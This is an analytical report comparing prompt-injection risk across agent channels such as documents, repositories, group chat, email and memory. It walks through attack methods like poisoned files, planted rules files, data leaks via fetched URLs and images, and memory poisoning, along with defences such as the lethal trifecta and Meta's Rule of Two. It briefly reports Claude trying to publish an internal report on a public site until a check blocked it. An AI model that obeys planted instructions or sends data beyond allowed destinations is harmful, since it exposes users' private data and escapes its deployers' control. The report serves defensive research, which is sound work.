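That average depends heavily on the choice of models. Three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had rates between 84% and 90%. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. The average for those two alone is about 33%. For a hostile supplier, the 57.0% rate for injections hidden in documents is more relevant than the 73.2% rate for injections added to the prompt, because a supplier normally cannot edit the user's request.

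Injections that told the model to replace a true detail with a false one succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 47.7% for injections that told it to ignore its instructions. Claude Sonnet never obeyed the second kind but accepted false details 45% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction, unlike an order to disregard the rules, looks like a normal part of the work.

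Searching for markers is a crude test of whether an injection succeeded. In one trial, Claude Sonnet warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning. In another, it reported an attempt to change a quoted price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040. Quoting a false price in order to reject it does no harm, but a search for that price might still count the response as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong's results suggest that such miscounting can be substantial.

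The damage from a corrupted document depends on who or what uses it. A buyer might choose the wrong supplier, or a worker might handle a chemical without the right protection. If other software reads the document and places an order automatically, the model can in effect place orders, even though its own permissions don't show this. A false summary saved to the company's collection may also appear in later answers as an internal document.

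An attacker who can edit existing documents can cause wrong answers without planting an instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered facts in passages that the retriever had already selected. On questions that models had answered correctly from clean passages, they answered wrongly 0.4% of the time with no passage altered, 35.7% with one and 72.0% with three. The last figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 51.5% to 92.0%. Models also declined to answer more often as the alterations increased, which is safer but makes the assistant less useful.

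Better resistance to injected instructions would not stop a model from repeating a false figure from a company file, because the model is doing what the user asked. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important details against more than one source. As when checking a supplier's bank details, this requires records that the attacker cannot also change.

### Files that others wrote and code that can run

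A file that the user wrote alone is about as safe as the user's own request, but a file from someone else, such as a job applicant's CV, lets that person put instructions in front of the model. The model reads either file as text, so planted text can do harm only by influencing the model or the person who reads its answer.

A code repository, the folder that holds a software project's code and notes, is more dangerous than a document because some of its text can enter the context with more authority. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) describes how a coding agent builds its first prompt by joining the product's standing instructions, any rules and skills files in its configuration, and the user's request. A rules file from the repository can therefore appear in the prompt alongside the user's request before the agent has looked at any code.

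Treating a project's rules files as instructions is reasonable when the user's team wrote them. It is much less reasonable when a programmer downloads a stranger's project, because the stranger then writes part of the agent's instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review, describes tests in which planted rules files often got coding agents to take harmful actions, including sending out data. It also describes an attack that used a planted issue, which is a bug report or request that outsiders can usually post to a public project. The issue led an agent to read private data in the user's other repositories, because the agent had access to all of them.

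Code in a repository can also do damage without influencing the model. *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a package whose hostile code runs as soon as a program loads it, so a probe that looks for injected instructions would miss it. The attacker still has to succeed twice, but the second step is now getting the agent to run the code, which is often easy because coding agents routinely install packages and run tests. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction could trigger the attack during normal work.

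The danger therefore depends on what the deployer lets the agent do with the files. An assistant that only explains a stranger's project can read the code without running it, so hostile code can only mislead it. If the assistant can also install the project, the stranger's code can run with whatever access the deployer has given the assistant.

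## Whether attack success rates can rank the channels

Most published attack success rates can't be used to rank the channels, because they come from tests with different models, tasks and attackers. A fair ranking would require testing one agent against similar attacks through each channel in turn. Such tests could check whether code that runs on installation is more dangerous than a document, and a mailbox more dangerous than a web search, as they appear to be.

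*LivePI*, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released in May 2026, comes closest. They ran OpenClaw on a server with working email, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, web access, a folder of invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tested the agent with each of five models. Each attack tried to make the agent email out wallet files, switch off the firewall, download and run a script, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved the goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked evidence such as outgoing mail and transaction records.

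The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded. The web posts were programming tutorials on a public site.

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Repository links (4 cases) | Local files (50 cases) | Email (50 cases) | Public web posts (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% |
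| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12% | 20% |

The repository column is the least reliable. Four successes in four cases are compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%, and the researchers ran each case only once. Some of the smaller gaps don't establish a real difference either. Zero successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so Opus 4.6 may be no better at resisting attacks in files than in email.

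Files, email and web posts make the best comparison, because the researchers used the same ten attack templates and five goals for all three. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 25% of file cases, 9% of email cases and 4% of web cases. But the user's request differed each time. In the file test, the user told the agent to complete every item on a to-do list, and the attacker had added to the list. In the email test, the user asked the agent to check the five latest messages and reply. The 25% rate therefore applies to a file the user had told the agent to obey. The rate might be much lower for a brochure that the user only wants summarised.

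Most of this would be lost in an overall score. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 of 169 cases (10.7%), and 15 of those 18 were in group chat. In the other cases its rate was about 2%, compared with 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the test had included 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, every model's overall rate would have been much higher, even with no change in the agent.

### Group messages that arrived as the user's

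A model that resisted nearly every attack by email failed every time in group chat. The researchers found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The software marked text from tools, such as emails and web pages, as tool output, but it gave group chat messages the role "user", the same role as messages from the agent's owner. Anyone in the group could therefore send the model messages under the owner's role.

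The attacker only had to mention the agent by name and state the goal openly, using an account that had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. This resembles direct prompt injection by someone other than the user.

So the 100% rate reflects one version of OpenClaw, with its default setting for groups, more than group chat in general. Another product could label the same messages as third-party text. *LivePI* did not test that arrangement, so it is unclear how far the rate would fall. It might not fall to the rate for email, since Ye and colleagues found that a model can mistake text worded like a user's request for a real one, despite its label.

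Text that a user pastes in also arrives under the user's label, and here too a model upgrade can affect resistance to injection differently in different channels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste in. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from Opus 5 that they should plan for. A deployer who had ranked web pages as riskier than pasted text under the old model would have to check that ranking again after the upgrade.

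### Three tests with three different weak points

Developers and security firms usually report results by setting: coding, screen control, or tool use, in which an agent calls services such as a mailbox or a shop. One setting can include several channels. A coding agent might read code comments, bug reports and web pages in a single session, so even a reliable ranking of settings would not rank the channels within them. The largest tests are still organized by setting, and the security firm Gray Swan ran three of these tests.

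*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks that people submitted to its competitions. It kept those that had worked on several models and runs them against newer ones. Shade, the third test, is an attacking program that improves through trial and error, with some human guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from the benchmark and Shade.

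| Test | Target | What the rate measures | Tool use | Coding | Screen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models combined | Share of attempts | 4.82% | 2.51% | 3.13% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | Share of attempts | Not tested | 9.26% | 0.07% |

The weakest setting differed from test to test. It was tool use in the competition, screen control on the benchmark, and coding against Shade. The results of the last two tests differed even though they had the same target.

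The competition's ranking of the channels may partly reflect how the organisers designed it. They based the coding scenarios on real coding-agent transcripts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the other scenarios did. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The ranking also differed between models. Attacks succeeded most often through screen control for Opus 4.5 (1.1%, compared with 0.6% for tool use) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%, compared with 8.9%).

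Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final reply with no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the requirement in about half of those, so counting the action alone would have nearly doubled its rate.

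The benchmark evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker in screen control seems to rest on very few successful attacks. Anthropic reports five in about 7,100 runs across all settings, and most of the five were in screen control. With so few, the size of the gap between screen control and coding is very uncertain.

### When an older model answers

The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 for requests that look like hacking, which inflated Fable 5.1's figures in the browser tests, also explains the Shade result for coding. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the coding requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled. Fable 5.1 itself handled 369 requests, and no attack on them succeeded.

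Opus 4.8 handled only 10% of requests in screen control, so Shade's comparison of the two settings largely compares two models, Opus 4.8 in coding and Fable 5.1 in screen control.

Whether to discount the 9.26% depends on what a deployer wants to know. Access to Fable 5.1 includes the fallback, so the figure is a fair result for the service without probes. With probes, the rate was 2.05%. A safeguard against misuse of the model for hacking had made the coding agent easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

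The figure is nearly useless for judging Fable 5.1 itself, because the classifier filtered the requests before they reached the model and may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. The 369 clean results therefore don't prove that the model would have resisted the other attacks.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, fallback made no visible difference. Opus 4.8 took over in about half of the coding runs, but across all settings, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. One possible reason is that Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models, whereas the benchmark's attacks came from people who had been targeting models from many companies.

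Fallback probably also explains why Opus 5 seemed to get worse between July and September. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) gives 0.56% as the share of attempts in which Shade's coding attacks succeeded. The September document gives 2.68% for the same model on the same number of scenarios, but by then Anthropic was counting fallback responses, and Opus 4.8 had handled 57% of the requests.

A wrong setting had a larger effect. Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, which developers call thinking. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used it, because the default had changed. The published rate for Opus 5 in screen control without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the correction in September, about nine times as high. The rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18%. The September runs also included fallback, but that applied both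 with and without thinking, so the correction is the likelier cause of the rise. Two deployers who gave the same model the same screen could face very different risks if one had turned thinking off to save money.

### A stronger attacker on the same channel

For its September tests, Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking on.

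| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5's attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% with no change in the channel or the scenarios. It had less than a third of Fable 5.1's rate against the earlier attacker, but the highest rate of the four, above Fable 5.1's, against the stronger one.

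Fallback also affected the results. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and attacks succeeded on close to nine in ten of those. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, whereas some succeeded against Opus 5 directly. Probes changed the order again, because they blocked most of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 but few of those that worked on Sonnet 5. Based on these numbers, a company building its own agent might reasonably pick Sonnet 5 if it doesn't use probes, but would have a slight reason to prefer Fable 5.1 if it does.

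Anthropic reasonably regards the stronger attacker as a stress test with a highly permissive threat model. Shade trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. A stranger who plants a comment in a public repository normally can't practise against the victim's own set-up, so the 90.93% success rate is not a forecast for real attacks.

The result still undermines comparisons between channels, because a channel can have a low attack success rate either because it is hard to attack or because nobody has yet put much work into attacking it. Anthropic gives figures for the stronger Shade only in coding. Opus 5's 0.18% in screen control came from a different attacker on 14 scenarios, and we can't tell from that rate whether a similarly determined effort would have left it near zero or pushed it past 50%.

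The same thing has happened to defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Those rates came from tests with attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

The competition also showed that success rates depend heavily on which model the attacks had first beaten. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A low success rate for a channel is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a capable attacker if the attacks were collected on an easy target. The choice of attacks can also change the order of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly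 the weakest during the competition, but in the rerun its rate of 45% was lower than Qwen3 VL's 53%.

### A benchmark that grew

In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. A deployer who read only these two numbers might conclude that Opus 5 had become easier to attack.

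The benchmark had grown in the meantime from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The September runs also included fallback, but fallback did not weaken either Fable model on the benchmark, so the newer attacks and scenarios are the more likely cause.

Gray Swan has good reason to keep adding material, because developers train their models against known attacks and a test that never changes soon measures little except familiarity with those attacks. But the additions mean that scores from different editions can't be compared. Scores within the September edition can be, and they were 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Anthropic also stopped reporting scores for models that participants in recent competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it and make it look worse than its rivals.

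### One attempt and two hundred

Test results differ partly because there are two ways of counting success. An attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while a scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

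The attempt-level rate is relevant when an attacker sends one message to many people. If an attack works on 0.5% of agents and reaches a thousand inboxes, the sender can expect about five successes. The scenario-level rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying against one victim. It depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow, so a scenario-level rate from Anthropic's browser tests, with ten attempts per scenario, can't be compared with one from Shade, with 200.

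A simple formula connects single attempts with repeated ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

According to the website Superalign, which summarized Anthropic's results, Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in screen control 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. The formula then gives 1 − 0.822^10, or 86%, after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The reported figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

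The same thing happens with other models, including in the figures that The Decoder published for Opus 4.5.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Rate from the formula | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Shade, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
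| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, and the gap is widest where there are many attempts. One would expect this if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and half of all attempts succeed in one of them while none succeed in the other nine. The average rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. The true figure is about 10%, because the attacker almost always succeeds in the easy scenario and never in the rest. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later screen-control tests had 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios.

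An average over many scenarios can understate the risk to any one deployer. A company's assistant, with its particular inbox and instructions, is more like a single scenario than like the average. If that scenario is easy to attack, an attacker may need only two or three tries.

Learning has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker can drop what fails and build on what works. In the competition, successes mostly rose in proportion to attempts, which suggests that persistence alone didn't make participants more efficient. But successes against some models rose suddenly once participants found a working template and reused it. Variations of one template, which presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

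Attack success rates can mislead when a report doesn't say how they were counted. Against Opus 4.6 with safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of screen-control scenarios. That fits VentureBeat's statement that persistent attackers breach the defences more than half the time, but the share of individual attempts that succeeded must have been lower. For coding, the same set of results shows no successes, even after 200 attempts.

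### What a fair ranking would take

To rank channels properly, a test would have to use the same model, software, user request and attacker goal on every channel, give the attacker equal time on each, and repeat every case often enough to separate real differences from chance. No published test meets all of these conditions, though *LivePI* met some of them for files, email and web posts.

Even then, the rates would rank the channels only by vulnerability, and a deployer also needs to know how likely an attack is on each one. An attacker had to be a member of the group to use OpenClaw's group-chat weakness, while anyone can publish a tutorial. A private group of eight colleagues might go for years without an attack, so a 100% success rate there could matter less than a 2% rate on a public mailbox.

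The most dependable differences between channels are those with a known mechanism. If the software gives outsiders' messages the user's role, or if the agent runs code that outsiders wrote, a deployer has good reason to treat the channel as high-risk without waiting for a precise attack success rate. An engineer can check for both by looking at how the product is built. For example, OpenClaw's treatment of group messages was visible in its code before anyone sent an attack.

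For closer comparisons, such as email with shared files, a deployer will learn more by trying the same attacks on its own agent, using its staff's actual requests. The results will soon be out of date because new models replace old ones quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for Fable 5.1's successor ten weeks after Anthropic published the results for Fable 5.1.

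## Why a channel's risk depends on what else the model can reach

Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a link that fills in the message box on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. In a default session, the attacker could reach the user's past conversations and saved memory. If the user had given Claude more permissions by turning on connectors, the same hidden text could do much more damage, because the attacker could also get Claude to read files, send messages and operate other services.

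An attack success rate leaves this out, so a deployer also has to look at all the model's permissions together.

### From a successful injection to actual harm

The argument for judging permissions in combination assumes that some injections will succeed. Willison's newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises the main evidence, a study by Nasr and colleagues of adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. About 500 human attackers, competing for $20,000, defeated all 12.

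More recent results are better for defenders, but nobody has shown that an adaptive attacker's success rate is zero, and the premise needs only a rate above zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running its coding agent in auto mode, but the testers had developed those attacks against an older model. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger got the same product to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page.

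The next premise is that harm requires both a source, where the model reads injected instructions, and a sink, through which those instructions do damage. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) states that an injection does real harm only if it moves private data somewhere unauthorised or triggers a power that the agent was not supposed to have. This is slightly too strict, since a false summary can do harm without either. For other kinds of harm, a deployer can stop an attack at the sink as well as at the source.

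OpenAI uses this approach in ChatGPT. A mechanism called Safe Url looks for outgoing requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way. This can prevent a leak even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

If harm needs both a source and a sink, reviewing each permission separately will miss some dangers. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives an example with skills, which are add-on packages for agents. One skill reads files and another connects to the network. Under a policy that forbids having both abilities, each skill is allowed separately, but an agent with both installed is not. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains that safe parts can make an unsafe combination, even though every part of a safe combination is safe.

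### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that lets an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because it does not require an email account. Loading an image can leak data, as in the Superhuman case, and so can a link that the user clicks.

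Companies usually fix these flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who assemble their own agents don't have that protection. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, which makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers. Willison's example of a single tool with all three abilities is a connector for GitHub, a site that hosts code. The connector could read bug reports from strangers, open private repositories, and publish proposed changes containing what it found there.

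Willison advises removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out. He thinks the last is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach. Willison is sceptical of filters that catch 95% of attacks, since a determined attacker will look for the ones that get through.

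### How a second channel multiplies the risk

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the trifecta in 12,230 publicly available MCP tools. They confirmed by testing that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three abilities: 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two tools could do all three, so checking each tool separately for the complete trifecta would have found almost nothing. But combining one tool of each kind also completes the trifecta, and there are about 37 million such combinations.

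Zhao and colleagues built ten combinations of tools, mostly chosen at random from different suppliers, and tried each one ten times in the code editor Cursor with automatic execution turned on. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and attacks succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials. The one that never leaked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. The researchers concluded that attacks work better when the tools are related. Related tools are also the ones users most want to combine.

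A simple count shows how the risk grows. A data thief needs a channel to carry in instructions, a store of private data and a way out, so:

possible theft routes = channels open to outsiders × private stores × ways out

The number of routes by which injected instructions can steal private data is the number of sources outsiders can write to, times the number of private data stores, times the number of ways to send data out. A company assistant that can only read a private file store, which outsiders cannot write to, has 0 × 1 × 0 = 0 routes. An assistant that can only browse the web has 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 routes, since a web request can carry data out but there is no private data to steal. Adding browsing to the file assistant gives it 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route.

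Now the company connects a mailbox, which takes in outside text, holds private data and can send messages. A mailbox by itself has one route, but adding it to this assistant creates seven more, raising the total from one to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For example, a web page could now lead the assistant to send out someone's email, and a stranger's email could lead it to send out company files.

These counts are not probabilities, because an attacker needs only one route, and a second adds little if the first already works well. A model that refuses a planted instruction blocks every route that depends on that instruction. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used one set of tools and three simple attacks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. But when an attack gets through, each added connector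 can increase both the data the attacker can steal and the number of places where the attack can start. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects a data warehouse, two project trackers, an email account and a customer support system. An instruction planted in any of them could draw data from all five.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, inspired partly by Willison's trifecta and partly by a rule for developers of Google's Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

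- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties and cannot be split by starting a new session with a fresh context window, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the deployer needs another reliable way to check them.

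| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| What needs protection | Private data | Private data and sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Period covered | Not specified | One session |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require supervision |

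An agent might read customers' bug reports and be able to restart a company's servers, but have no access to private data and no way to send anything out. Such an agent has only one part of the trifecta, exposure to untrusted content. Under the Rule of Two it has all three properties, because the bug reports are untrusted, the servers are sensitive systems, and restarting them changes state. Willison welcomed the rule for this reason, noting that the trifecta covers only data theft.

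A deployer can enforce such a rule in ordinary software. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a fictional company whose filter never lets an agent both read the database and send external email in the same task. If other parts of the system grant both permissions, the filter removes the permission to send.

### Three ways to build an email assistant

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. Without restrictions, it has all three properties, and one spam message could make it forward the inbox to an attacker. Meta offers three designs that each limit one property, and the user loses something different in each.

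**Without untrusted input (BC).** Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still use the inbox and reply unattended, but it can't help the user with messages from new customers, job applicants or anyone else who isn't a trusted sender. Injected instructions can still arrive in forwarded messages or from a trusted sender's stolen account.

**Without sensitive access (AC).** Email-Bot can read anything and send freely but has no access to real private data. Meta suggests a test environment for training. This may suit a developer, but the user loses nearly everything they wanted because the assistant cannot work with their inbox.

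**Without free communication (AB).** Email-Bot reads all the mail and drafts replies, but a person must check any reply to anyone other than a trusted recipient before Email-Bot can send it. The user still gets full summaries, and having to review some replies is probably the smallest loss for most people.

Allowing a model to send messages only to trusted recipients can still leave a way for data to get out. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could send data to an attacker's website. Displaying the message created another outward channel, even though the user was a trusted recipient.

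Meta applies the rule to three other agents. A travel assistant can search the web and use a customer's private details, but a person confirms every booking and payment. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms on any site, but only in an isolated browser that is not logged in to the user's accounts. An internal coding agent can change production systems without constant approval, but software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it.

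### Changing the combination during a session

An agent can move from one permitted pair of properties to another without starting a new session. In Meta's example, it begins by using the internet with no access to private data, so it has A and C. Before it opens the company's internal systems, the software disables communication. The agent now has A and B. It may have read a planted instruction on the web, but it can no longer send internal data to the attacker.

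The software has to disable communication before it opens the internal systems, or the agent would briefly have all three properties. It also has to disable actions that change state, not only messaging, because property C includes both. An agent that could still edit internal records might follow a web page's instruction to corrupt them.

The switch is one-way because the web page's text stays in the context window. If the software restored communication after the agent had read internal files, the context would hold both the planted instruction and the private data, and the agent would have a way to send the data out. The agent can safely communicate again only in a new session that inherits neither. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, a program that has read untrusted material likewise does not regain its earlier permissions.

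### Harm without private data

Willison objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent with those two properties can do damage even without access to private data. Meta's research assistant, for instance, could submit abusive comments through the forms it fills in.

Part of Meta's reply is that property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without it should be unable to change anything important. Meta also relabelled the pairs of properties as lower risk. Meta's reply answers the objection in principle, but the deployer now has to decide which systems are sensitive. A public social media account contains little private data, but an agent that posted the wrong thing there could badly harm its owner. If the deployer classes the account as a sensitive system, an agent that reads the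 web and posts there has all three properties and needs supervision.

Meta also acknowledges that the rule leaves other risks in place, including spam, misinformation in an agent's answers and the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic describes one such mistake from its own offices, where Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the report failed to upload to an internal drive. An automated check blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, and restricting what Claude could read would not have prevented the mistake.

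### A new session with an old memory

The Rule of Two applies to one session at a time, which works only if a new session carries nothing over from earlier ones. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested an email assistant whose long-term memory did carry information between sessions. They had an attacking program refine a malicious email, which the assistant read once, saving the planted instruction. The assistant then went through 100 ordinary sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as taxes or health. The attack counted as a success if the assistant emailed that information to the attacker.

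With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of test cases, depending on the type of memory. With GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. When the assistant had no long-term memory, the rates were 5% and 0%.

A deployer could apply the rule to every session and still be vulnerable. Suppose the assistant reads strangers' email in one session but cannot send any, and in another it can send email but does not open the inbox. Each session seems to have only two properties. But if the second session retrieves a memory that came from a stranger's email, it also has untrusted input.

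Piet and colleagues closed this gap by labelling every memory saved after the assistant had read email. The software blocked sending in any session that opened the inbox or retrieved a labelled memory. No attack succeeded, but with Gemini and one common type of memory, the average success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%, because two of the seven kinds of task, both of which required sending, failed every time.

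Relying on the model to keep such text out of its memory would be risky. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes ten attempts to plant false memories in Claude. Claude raised a concern in all ten but still saved the false information in five.

### Requests that look like reading

Fetching a web page sends information as well as retrieving it, because the site's owner can see which address the visitor requested. If an attacker can influence the choice of address, the request can carry private data. A tool that only fetches pages may therefore have both property A and property C.

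To stop the model from composing an address with stolen data in it, Anthropic restricted its fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. It made an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. Willison (2026) reports that the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude's memory. Anthropic then removed the exception.

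Search queries can leak data too. Willison describes an attack on Notion, an app for notes and documents, in which a PDF caused its agent to put confidential client information into a web search. Search is therefore a fairly safe channel for an assistant with no access to private data, but less safe for one that can also read company files.

A list of approved sites reduces the danger without removing it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to certain sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. When applying the Rule of Two, a deployer should ask who could receive data through a tool, even if the tool's name suggests that it only reads.

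### People who approve everything

The rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person supervises it. Anthropic tested how well such supervision works by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, a permission prompt appeared for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

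The participants were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with auto mode. But Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people approve out of habit. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though they may reject a plan because it is a poor approach rather than a dangerous one. A deployer may get better supervision by asking people to make a few important decisions than by interrupting them at every step.

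Even a careful user can miss an attack when every step looks reasonable. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) discusses an agent that fetches a web page, reads a local file and sends data to an outside address. Each action is valid alone, and the attack is visible only in the sequence. To judge the request to send the data, the user would need to know where the data came from and why the agent was sending it.

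Sometimes the software does not ask for approval. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) identifies 89 vulnerabilities that agents' approval settings should have covered. Attackers could still exploit 31 of them, because the agent could act without checking the settings or because the settings omitted the operation.

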